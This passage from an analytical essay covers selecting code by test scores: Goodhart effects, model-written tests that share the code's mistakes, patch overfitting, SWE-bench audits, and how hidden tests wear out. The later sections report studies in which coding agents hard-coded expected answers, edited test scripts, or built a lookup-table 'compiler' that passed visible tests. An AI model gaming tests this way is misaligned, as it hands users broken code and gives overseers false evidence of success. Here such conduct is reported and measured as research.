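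How much harm selection does depends on how extreme the errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the law is weak when errors are normally distributed, so harder selection still improves the goal, but by less than the score suggests. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large real differences, the correlation between measure and goal becomes negative among the top scores. The memorised invoice service has an error of this size, since it could be hundreds of times faster than a genuine one. If one candidate in 100 takes that shortcut and still passes the tests, the fastest candidate will be a memorised one 15% of the time in a group of 16 and 63% of the time in a group of 100.

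If readability has a steady negative correlation with speed, a team that selects for speed will get real gains in speed but code that is harder to read, and its speed measurements will not show the loss of readability.

### Search and design

Alex Flint argues in the essay *Search versus design* that engineering by search tends to produce things people cannot understand. Flint says a designer alternates between construction, which means putting pieces together until something works, and factorization, which means dividing the result into parts that each have a short and accurate description. A programmer might write one long function to get an import working, then split off a piece and label it "reads a file and returns a list of customers". Anyone can then use that piece without knowing how it works. People use databases this way, thinking about rows and tables rather than where the bits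 are in memory.

Flint calls a thing comprehensible if it has such a description, consists of comprehensible parts, and needs only limited "glue" to join them. A car meets this definition fairly well, but a tree doesn't, although people have studied trees for centuries.

Search makes something, scores it, and then keeps it or tries again, with no factorization step. Nearly all valid Python programs are tangled, and someone going through them in turn would take a very long time to reach one that could pass a code review. A process that ignores comprehensibility will therefore produce something tangled by default. Even if it starts from a tidy program, Flint expects most steps to make the program less tidy, because far more of the nearby programs are untidy.

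According to Flint, this matters because of trust. Suppose a neural network has learned to sort lists of numbers and has passed every test. The tests have a longest list and a largest number, and they don't show what happens beyond those limits. A reader can follow the steps of a short sorting program and see that they work for any list. Flint notes that the US aviation regulator relies on both flight tests and the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works.

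Flint also discusses a more hopeful argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin about models trained on data. A finite dataset cannot single out one best model, so many usually perform almost equally well, and some of these are probably simple enough to understand. Similarly, there may often be a readable program that performs nearly as well as the highest-scoring one, but selecting by score alone does not favor it.

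### Thompson's tone detector

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a hardware experiment that is a nearly pure case of search. It used a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a 10 × 10 corner of the chip and no clock. This is hard because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat about 100,000 times more slowly.

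Thompson started with 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that configure those cells. A computer loaded each setting onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the setting by the difference in average output voltage between them. It copied the best setting into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with a few random changes. The output was clean after about 4,100 generations, and the run of 5,000 took two to three weeks.

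The final circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet holding their values constant made the circuit work less well, and in one case much less well. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Human designers normally rule out such interactions by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts affect each other, so that they can reason about each one. This approach, as Thompson describes it, is close to Flint's factorization, and the experiment deliberately left it out.

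Nobody had selected for portability either. When Thompson loaded the winning configuration onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations there were enough to restore perfect performance. The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range that occurred during the run, but it began to make errors when the chip was hotter (43°C) or colder (23.5°C). This suggests that varying the conditions during selection can produce tolerance to them. Thompson planned to use this by scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures.

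This is one run on one small task, so it shows that selection can produce such a circuit but is weak evidence of how often it will. The run also started from random bits, which matters a great deal when comparing it with coding agents.

### Why evolved programs grow

Researchers in genetic programming, which breeds programs by mixing and mutating them at random, have long noticed that the programs get longer without getting better. In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) compared runs with and without selection by score, using a standard exercise in which a program steers a simulated ant along a trail. They found that selection caused the growth.

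Their explanation is another counting argument, and it doesn't require length to be correlated with score. Someone could add ten lines to a short working program without changing what it does, such as lines that set a variable nothing uses. There are 1,024 ways to include or leave out those lines, and all 1,024 programs get the same score. Only one has none of the extra lines, while 252 have exactly five. Once the search stops finding improvements, most of the new programs that survive only match their parents' scores, and far more of the matching programs are long than short.

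An older theory held that programs grow because useless code protects them, since random changes to that code do no harm. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* tests this theory, finds it incomplete, and attributes most of the growth to how scores are distributed over the possible programs.

Programs also grow in loops where a language model makes the changes. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) describes bloat in such a loop, similar to that in genetic programming, and reports that controlling it made the code easier to interpret and the search more effective. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found that models tend to write more complex code when prompted repeatedly, and that the extra complexity sometimes hurts performance.

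Programs don't always grow under selection. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the best program for a mathematical task was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.7 times as many numerical constants. On the contest problems, where the starting programs were already large, neither length nor the number of constants typically grew. Both groups of runs used selection, so selection alone can't explain the difference. Unlike Langdon and Poli's experiments, these included no runs without selection for comparison. Some of the growth on the mathematical tasks may come from asking a model to improve a program, since the model can respond by adding something.

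In the same recordings, other unmeasured features also changed with the score. Edits that brought in an outside library had about 3.6 times the odds of raising the score, and they were more common in the ancestry of the winning programs. Each added library is one more thing for a team to keep up to date, which the score did not measure. A language model labelled only 104 such edits, and this was the one label on which it agreed poorly with a human checker.

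### Candidates that imitate human code

Flint's counting argument assumes that candidates are drawn at random from all possible programs. But language models learn from code that people wrote, much of it divided into named functions so that other people could work on it, and their output follows those habits. Even if tangled programs outnumber readable ones by an astronomical factor, a model is far less likely to write most of them than to write a readable one.

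The formula gives how far selection moves a quality from the average candidate, and Flint's argument is mainly about where that average lies. If readability has no correlation with the score, selection leaves it at the average, which is terrible for random programs and about as good as human code for a language model's. With a correlation of −0.2, the best of 16 is 0.35 standard deviations less readable than the model's typical program. That is a real loss, but the program is still far easier to understand than Thompson's circuit. So for a single choice among a few candidates, the reply to Flint seems right, and the tangled result that Flint expects by default is unlikely.

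The reply is weaker for long loops, because each round starts from the last winner. The average itself therefore moves, and imitation of human code can only partly hold it in place. A model that continues a messy file will tend to imitate the mess. Companies also train coding models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned high scores, often on tests. This training is also a long run of selection, and it happens before a team sees its first candidate. A model trained this way may still write readable code, but the fact that it first learned from human code is not enough to show that it will.

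Part of Flint's argument also holds when there is only one candidate. Flint requires a description to be accurate as well as simple, and a test suite normally checks neither. An agent can name a function "get customer's own invoice", leave out the ownership check, and still pass every test. The unguarded invoice service is easy to read, and its clear names might even reassure a reader who doesn't look at the code underneath. Imitation makes a program look as if it was designed to be understood, and usually does make it somewhat easier to understand, but someone has to read the code to find out whether the descriptions are true.

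The essay largely leaves out a way that selection could also favor tidy programs. Over many rounds, the agent may find a tidy program easier to improve, because it can change one part without breaking the others. Descendants of tidy programs would then win more often in later rounds, even if the selector used only the score. Flint does acknowledge that natural selection has produced some modular structure in living things, but adds that they remain much harder to understand than machines.

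### What decides the sign

The effect of selection on readability therefore depends on whether the programs that pass the tests tend to be more or less readable than those that fail. They are likely to be more readable when passing and readability have a common cause. A model that has understood the task may write a program that is both correct and clear, while one that hasn't may add special cases until the tests pass. The experiments by Stroebl and colleagues fit this pattern: wrong programs that passed the original tests had poorer style than correct ones.

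However, a common cause doesn't guarantee much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a model that scores answers might learn to give long ones higher scores because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting by its scores would then yield longer answers that are no better. Correct programs may also need extra branches for awkward inputs, which would make them harder to read than incorrect programs that ignore those inputs. When programs are selected for speed, a negative correlation becomes more plausible among the fastest ones.

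The spread among candidates also matters, because the formula multiplies the correlation by σ. Van Stein and Kotthoff found that different models have different coding styles. A pool from several models probably varies more in readability than a pool from one, so selection could change readability more, in either direction.

The largest comparison of passing and failing code is *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026). Huang, Mahmud and colleagues ran standard quality tools on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark. Overall, passing programs were longer than failing ones but scored better on the maintainability index, which is based on a program's size, branching and comments. Among the 29 models also tested on HumanEval, another benchmark, the more accurate ones tended to write more maintainable code, and the link between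 accuracy and length was weaker.

These results pool many models and problems, which can hide what happens within one kind of task. For hard problems, the paper gives ten models' averages for all their programs and for only those that passed. The passing programs had fewer lines of code than the full set for eight of the ten models and a lower maintainability index for nine. Both results are the reverse of the overall pattern. One likely reason is that models pass easy problems more often and solve them with short programs, which raises the index of passing programs as a group. Stronger models also tend to write longer code and pass more often. On the hard problems, passing programs also had less branching for all ten models, so they were generally less maintainable as measured by the index but more maintainable as measured by branching.

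Even these averages combine many different problems, whereas a team chooses among candidate programs for one problem. Researchers may be able to study that choice without generating new programs. LiveCodeBench has ten programs from each model for each problem, with up to 1,055 problems, and Huang and colleagues analysed only the first of each ten. Where some of the ten pass and others fail, researchers could compare the two groups, with people judging a sample for readability because the automatic measures disagree. This would show whether choosing short programs that pass tends to improve or worsen qualities the tests don't check, such as readability. Selection by speed and repeated selection over many rounds on a large codebase would each need separate measurement.

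## Tests that share the mistakes of the code

The calculations so far have treated the tests as separate from the code, but in practice the same model often writes both, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in CodeMonkeys. An agent could take the invoice service's one-sentence specification to mean that any signed-in customer may fetch any invoice. It would then leave out the ownership check and write no test for one. It might even write a test requiring that one customer can fetch another's invoice, which the insecure candidate would pass and the correct one would fail.

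Suppose that a model misreads one task in five, that each task has only one likely misreading, and that code passes the tests when both follow the same reading and fails otherwise. If the test-writer also misreads one task in five, but independently, code and tests agree on 68% of tasks. Both are wrong on 4% of tasks, so about 6% of the passing programs are wrong. If the tests always follow the code's reading, every program passes and 20% are wrong, the same as with no tests. If the test-writer still misreads one task in five but repeats 60% of the code's misreadings, 14% of the passing programs are wrong. Adding more tests based on the same reading as the existing ones doesn't change these numbers. When code and tests share a misreading, f, the chance that a wrong program passes, is close to 100%.

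### How CodeT selects by agreement

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of choosing code using model-written tests, and later researchers still compare their own methods with it. A model writes perhaps 100 candidate programs for a task. Under a separate instruction, the same model writes up to 500 tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output. The system runs every candidate on every test and groups the candidates that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of candidates in it by the number of tests they pass, then submits a candidate from the top group.

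*B4* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four candidate programs for adding two numbers and five tests, two of which expect wrong answers. Two correct candidates pass the three valid tests, while one wrong candidate passes four tests, including both invalid ones. Counting passed tests would therefore pick the wrong candidate. CodeT picks a correct one because it multiplies the number of candidates that pass the same tests by the number of those tests, which gives the correct pair a score of 6 and the wrong candidate a score of 4.

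On HumanEval, CodeT raised the share of problems solved by OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. For 92.1% of the problems, at least one of the 100 candidate programs was correct.

CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike. Both assumptions fail when the programs and tests share a misreading of the problem. With a weaker OpenAI model, 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a correct candidate that CodeT didn't rank first. Chen and colleagues went through these by hand and attributed about 80% to the model's failure to understand the problem. The rest involved ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases or missing import statements. In one ambiguous problem, the program must sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if it is even. Four candidates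 added up the whole list and three added only the first and last values, and CodeT ranked the incorrect group of four first.

Generating more candidate programs can make this problem worse. If a task can be read in two ways and each candidate independently has a 60% chance of following the wrong reading, most candidates will follow the wrong reading 68% of the time when there are five candidates and 98% of the time when there are 101.

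*Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, by Liu, Xue and colleagues, describes a system meant to avoid selecting wrong code because it passes wrong tests. The system keeps the inputs of the model's tests, ignores the expected answers, and compares the candidates' outputs with each other. It also uses a score for code quality. Wrong expected answers therefore do no harm, but the system probably helps much less when most candidates misread the task in the same way, since their outputs will also agree.

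### One false sentence in the task

In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shared mistake. They took tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval+, MBPP and LiveCodeBench and prepared three versions of each description: the original, one with an added sentence that was true but irrelevant, and one with an added sentence that was false. For HumanEval+ and MBPP, they falsely stated that the input was already sorted. The hidden tests stayed the same and included unsorted inputs.

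A model then wrote both 64 candidates and a set of tests from each version. The selector kept the candidate that passed the largest share of those tests. The five models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small DeepSeek model and GPT-4o-mini. The largest Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters (numerical weights), gave these results on HumanEval+.

| Share of tasks | Original description | With the false sentence |
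|---|---|---|
| First candidate correct | 83.7% | 69.4% |
| Selected candidate correct | 85.8% | 72.0% |
| At least one of 64 candidates correct | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| Correct candidate available, wrong one selected | 4.7% | 12.0% |

The false sentence lowered the first candidate's correctness by 14 points, and selecting from 64 candidates recovered less than three of those points. The share of tasks where the selected candidate was correct fell in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.4 points overall. The share where the selector passed over a correct candidate rose in all 11, by 4.3 points overall, although only four of those increases were statistically significant on their own.

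The tests had changed along with the code. On the original descriptions, 40.6% of the list inputs in the 32-billion model's tests were unsorted, so they could expose a program that relied on sorting. The false sentence cut this share to 21.8%, while with the irrelevant sentence it was 41.8%. In one case, the winning program stopped at the first even number in a list and assumed that every later number was even. That assumption fails even for some sorted lists, such as 2, 3, but none of the model's tests contained a list with the mix of odd and even numbers that would have revealed the error.

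To separate the effect on the tests from the effect on the code, He and colleagues kept one set of candidates fixed and removed the false sentence only from the test-writer's instructions. The rate at which the selector passed over a correct candidate then fell by 2.9 points when the 7-billion Qwen model wrote the tests and by 7.9 points when the 32-billion one did. Writing 30 tests instead of five made no difference on HumanEval+ and reduced these errors by only 2.6 points on MBPP.

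The researchers then added evidence from outside the original tests, using the 7-billion-parameter model on HumanEval+. On tasks that looked risky, they added new candidates to the pool, and GPT-4o-mini read each candidate and scored how far it relied on unjustified assumptions. Combining this score with the test results raised the share of selected candidates that were correct from 77.0% to 81.8%, and repeating the scoring from several angles raised it to 82.4%. When the researchers selected from the same enlarged pool using the original tests alone, the gain was 0.7 percentage points.

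A team would probably see a smaller gain, because the model wrote the new candidates from a description without the false sentence, and its instructions named sortedness as an assumption to avoid. The auditor chose from a pool containing these candidates even when its own instructions included the false sentence. A team that doesn't know which sentence is false can't remove it from the description. On LiveCodeBench, where the false sentence limited the size of the input, the gain was between zero and 1.4 points.

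A program that relies on a guarantee in its instructions is also doing what the instructions allow. The experiment is therefore closer to a case where the specification is wrong, perhaps because of an outdated sentence, than to one where the model misreads it. It provides direct evidence about selection but doesn't measure how often real specifications contain such errors.

All five models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and a current model may be less likely to rely on a suspicious guarantee. Within the Qwen family, the problem was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. On MBPP, when the pool contained a correct candidate, the false sentence increased the share of wrong selections by 14 percentage points for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and by six for the largest.

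### Three ways to lose a correct program

Selection by model-written tests can fail because the pool has no correct program, the tests can't tell a correct program from a wrong one, or the selector uses the test results badly. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) measured how much each cause contributes in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model wrote the tests and up to 500 candidate programs per task, and CodeT chose among the programs.

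The researchers recorded which tests each candidate passed and failed. No rule that uses only these results can separate a correct candidate from a wrong one with the same pattern. They therefore calculated how often an ideal selector would succeed if it always chose the best available pattern but couldn't distinguish between candidates that share it. CodeT's success rate falls below the ideal selector's because of its selection rule, and the ideal selector's rate falls below the share of tasks with a correct candidate because of the tests.

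| Benchmark | Correct program selected | Lost to the selection rule | Lost to the tests | No correct program in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |

BigCodeBench tasks have more complex instructions and call on many different functions. Out of 100 such tasks, the pool contained a correct program for about 80, and CodeT submitted one for about 55. A better selection rule could have fixed at most seven of the roughly 25 failures where the pool contained a correct program. The other 18 or 19 needed better tests, because the existing ones gave the same results for correct and wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, neither better tests nor a better rule would help with most of the failures, because the model never wrote a correct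 program for those tasks.

Shared misreadings explain only part of the loss from the tests, because a test-writer that understands a task perfectly can still leave out an awkward input. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. With 50 candidates per task, selecting programs with a visible portion of BigCodeBench's own tests gave a correct program on 67.8% of tasks, against 56.2% with the model's tests. The comparison somewhat favors the benchmark's tests, because the hidden tests came from the same collection.

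Using the 32-billion-parameter model instead of the 7-billion-parameter one to write tests for the same candidate programs changed CodeT's accuracy by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. Chen and colleagues had found larger effects in 2022, when tests from code-davinci-002 raised one weak model's accuracy on HumanEval by 11 points. The weak model's own tests were much less accurate, so it had more to gain from better ones.

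Selection is more accurate when a larger model writes both the code and the tests. On BigCodeBench, models with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters each produced at least one correct program in 50 attempts for about 76% of tasks. CodeT selected a correct program on 49.7% of tasks for the smaller model and 62.7% for the larger, so the share of tasks where a correct program was available but not selected roughly halved. Part of the reason is that more of the larger model's candidates are correct, which makes the biggest group of agreeing candidates more likely to be right. Selecting by a model's own tests should therefore lead to fewer wrong choices with stronger models on tasks they usually understand, but this is less reassuring for tasks where most of their candidates make the same mistake.

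### Knight and Leveson's experiment

People who write programs separately can also make the same mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, students at two American universities wrote the 27 programs that so often failed together. The researchers compared the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number expected if each program failed independently at its own rate. If 27 programs each failed independently on one input in 10,000, a million inputs would produce only three or four shared failures.

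*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures to common interpretations of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning. Even programmers who work separately may misread the same unclear sentence in a specification.

The result started a long dispute with supporters of N-version programming, which means running separately written versions of a program and taking the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop the method at UCLA, and his colleagues objected that the experiment was not a fair test because it hadn't followed the method's rules for organizing the work. Knight and Leveson defended their procedure in a 1990 reply. They had tested whether the versions fail independently, which the most optimistic reliability calculations require, and had not claimed that extra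 versions are useless. Stricter methods might well reduce shared failures, but a team would have to measure the reduction before counting on it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applies the earlier experiment's statistical test to 48 versions that coding agents wrote in several programming languages, and finds that they do not fail independently. Versions from different agents, and versions in different languages, failed on some of the same inputs. Shared failures were relatively less concentrated in the whole collection than within single languages, so mixing languages did add some variety. This evidence is newer than the false-sentence experiment and concerns whole agents, but it does not measure how well a selector chooses between versions.

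### Mixing models

Most measurements of how often different models make the same errors come from outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where questions usually had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this overlap arises because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, which would mislead people too. But the overlap was larger for models from the same company, and also larger when both models were accurate, even if they came from different companies.

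This also affects models that act as judges. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as an answer key for the others. The key overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted their wrong answers as correct whenever it contained the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it sometimes counted their correct answers as wrong.

AI models' forecasting errors overlap more than people's do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, versus 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by 8% when the correlation is 0.77 and by 32% when it is 0.2.

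Voting can do worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

These tests don't give a rate for code, where a program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. They are consistent with the CodeMonkeys result, where adding other systems' edits gave more problems at least one correct candidate, but the selector fell further short of picking a correct edit whenever there was one. Mixing models therefore looks more useful for producing candidates than for choosing between them by vote.

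Using a different model to write tests may matter less than giving it different information. In the false-sentence experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote tests for candidate programs from a Qwen model, so the code and tests came from different companies' models. When GPT-4o-mini's instructions also contained the false sentence, the share of tasks on which the selector passed over a correct program rose by 4.3 percentage points.

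## Programs that fit the tests instead of the task

Even when every test is correct, a program can pass by fitting those particular tests and little else. Researchers in automatic program repair found this problem years before coding agents existed. Their tools took a program with a bug and a test suite that failed because of it, tried many small changes (patches), and kept one that passed every test. This process is generate-and-select development applied to a single bug, so the results are direct evidence about selection, although the patches came from mechanical edits rather than a language model.

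### Repairs that deleted the feature

GenProg, the best-known of these tools, generated patches by genetic programming, and its developers reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. The researchers reran the original tests on the patches, this time checking the output. They then examined the patches that really passed and wrote new tests to expose the faults they found.

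| Tool | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passed | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (can only remove functionality) | – | 27 | 3 |

The first drop came from careless test scripts, some of which checked only that the program finished without reporting an error and ignored its output. The second drop came from patches that stopped the failure by removing the feature. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. Some of the deleted code performed safety checks, so the patches opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues demonstrated the problem by building Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. It did at least as well as the other three.

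An earlier study had asked programmers to work with GenProg's patches and found that the patches took less effort to maintain than human fixes. Qi and colleagues think this is less surprising given that most of the patches just remove functionality. A wrong program can look easier to maintain because it does less.

Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed each bad patch, and it produced no patches. The better tests eliminated the bad patches, but GenProg could rarely have written a correct one. A later tool's range of possible edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only three of those patches were within GenProg's range.

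In the same year, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the problem with hidden tests. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in a beginners' course. Each program had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a model solution. GenProg and RSRepair (also known as TrpAutoRepair) were given the instructor's tests, and the generated tests stayed hidden. The median patch passed all the tests the tools were given and 75% of the hidden ones. When a program was already nearly right, a patch was more likely to break hidden tests than to fix them.

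More thorough visible tests gave better patches, and the source of the tests also mattered. When Smith and colleagues swapped the suites, patches built on the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built on the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. Students' own fixes also failed hidden tests, and the tools did no worse than the students.

Researchers now call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it does what the developers intended. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers had seldom judged patches by correctness before Smith and colleagues' study.

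### SWE-bench after a second look

The same problem occurs with coding agents, although their candidate programs are much better. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) re-tested patches that agents had submitted to the public SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified rankings by December 2024. GPT-4o wrote extra tests for each task. When an agent's patch and the human developers' fix behaved differently on these tests, two of the researchers judged whether the original tests had been too weak.

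Researchers found 36 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, 28.4% of the passing patches in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. One task asked for a curve-fitting function in a plotting library to handle missing data, and the original test used two columns with values missing from the same rows. An agent's patch removed missing values from each column separately, so it passed that test but failed with an error when only one column had missing values.

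Those percentages cover only tasks already known to have weak tests. Yu and colleagues also found faults in the script that read the test logs. In total, 345 wrong patches had counted as passes. The effect on any one agent was smaller. The top entry on Verified lost seven of its 275 accepted patches (2.5%), which lowered its score from 55.0% to 53.6%. The true loss may be larger, since the extra tests can't have caught every wrong patch. These error rates describe agents' accepted work in general and don't isolate the effect of choosing among candidates.

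OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that demanded a particular implementation or a feature that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or specific wording from some tasks, so their training data had included those tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter in training from the project's later release notes. A program can therefore fit hidden tests because the model that wrote it learned the answers in training.

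OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. Human reviewers found weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, in 9.4% of the tasks, more than any other problem. The research group Epoch AI still runs the older benchmark, but its page *SWE-bench Verified* labels that benchmark "Flawed". The group deletes each project's later history before an agent starts so that the agent can't look up the human fix.

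### Shortcuts and honest partial solutions

The curve-fitting patch was an honest partial solution, meaning that it really attempted the whole task but got some cases wrong. The memorised invoice service was a shortcut, and so is changing or deleting a failing test.

Programs that handle only a narrow special case are harder to classify. Suppose both invoices in the tests carry 20% tax, and an agent writes a service that adds 20% to everything. The agent may have misunderstood the tax rules, or it may have noticed that 20% was enough to pass. Trying new invoices helps to separate genuine partial solutions, which will handle most of them, from memorised ones, which will handle none. But the 20% service could fall anywhere in between, depending on how many customers pay another rate. The distinction also matters because a team can finish a partial solution but has to throw a memorised one away.

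Selecting programs only by their results on visible tests keeps shortcuts as well as honest programs, and it favors the shortcut when the honest program passes fewer tests. This happened in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), where agents built 30 systems from scratch, from a small data-format parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests tried one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined the same features. An automatic search chose which version to build on in each round. In one run, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a table of the expected outputs for the visible test programs, and the search kept this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

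Deliberate shortcuts like this were rare. Far more often, features worked individually but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results could not find columns from a second table. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", which seems too broad. They say the database was not a deliberate exploit, and tests that combine features are probably harder as well.

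A team that saw only the visible scores would miss the gap, because every model's visible score was close to perfect. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though Claude Code with Opus 4.6 still had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in system size, with a lot of scatter. Further rounds of search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to nine but widened the compiler's by 25 points.

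### How often agents exploit tests

When a task is clear and the tests are fair, agents seldom write the tests' expected answers directly into their code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents from three companies on 145 hard contest problems and let them read and edit the test files. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers on 0.7% of the problems and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 on 2.1%. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, though it altered the test script once.

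On about a fifth of the problems, Claude Code also wrote narrow programs that relied on some pattern in the inputs. Most of these failed a visible test, so a selector would have rejected them. It would have kept six, three of which also passed the hidden tests.

Nine further problems had unfair tests that, for example, accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The three agents hard-coded answers on four, three and two of these problems, respectively.

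In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the task description. They told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the agent had exploited the tests. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those based on short contest problems. These percentages don't estimate how often agents exploit tests in ordinary work, where a program that follows the description can usually pass.

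The instructions made a large difference on the short problems. In a version where the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 exploited the tests 92% of the time under one of the looser instructions, and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. On the SWE-bench tasks, similar wording only lowered the rate from 66% to 54%, but a formal option to hand the task back to a person cut it to 9%. That option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

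Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the exploitation rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Resampling without a limit would do more harm. If a task has no honest solution and each new attempt has an independent 3% chance of exploiting the tests, the chance that at least one has exploited them reaches 50% after 23 attempts. The selector then accepts the exploiting program, and the team has no sign that the task was impossible.

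Anthropic's newer models exploit tests less often on the same tasks. Zhong and colleagues found lower rates for Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 than for the older Sonnet 3.7. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model exploited tests at a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when told not to. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

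The trend across companies is less clear. Zhong and colleagues saw less improvement among OpenAI's models, and on their SWE-bench tasks the more capable models generally exploited tests more. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all the models they tested. They add that a drop in test exploitation on a fixed set of problems may only mean that models now do it on harder ones. That seems plausible, since exploiting the tests gains little on a problem the model can solve.

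### How hidden tests wear out

The usual defence is to hide the tests. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, this cut successful exploitation of the tests to nearly zero, though the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Hidden tests immediately exposed the memorised compiler. But hidden tests give a fair estimate of how well a program works only until someone uses their results to choose between programs.

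Suppose a team has 100 hidden scenarios, drawn at random from customers' requests, and a program that satisfies 80% of those requests. Sixty of the scenarios pass whatever the agent does. The other 40 depend on 20 small decisions, such as how to round a total or what to show for an empty field, with two scenarios for each decision. Each decision has two options, and each option suits half of the affected requests, so neither is better in real use.

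For each decision, the agent tries both options, and the team keeps the one that passes more of the two hidden scenarios it affects. Half the time, both scenarios happen to pass with the same option and fail with the other. The rest of the time, each option passes one. The better-scoring option therefore passes 1.5 scenarios on average, while an option picked at random would pass one. After 20 decisions, the hidden score has risen from about 80 to about 90, even though the agent has not seen any of the scenarios and the program still satisfies 80% of real requests. With 10,000 scenarios, the same 20 decisions would inflate the score by only about one point.

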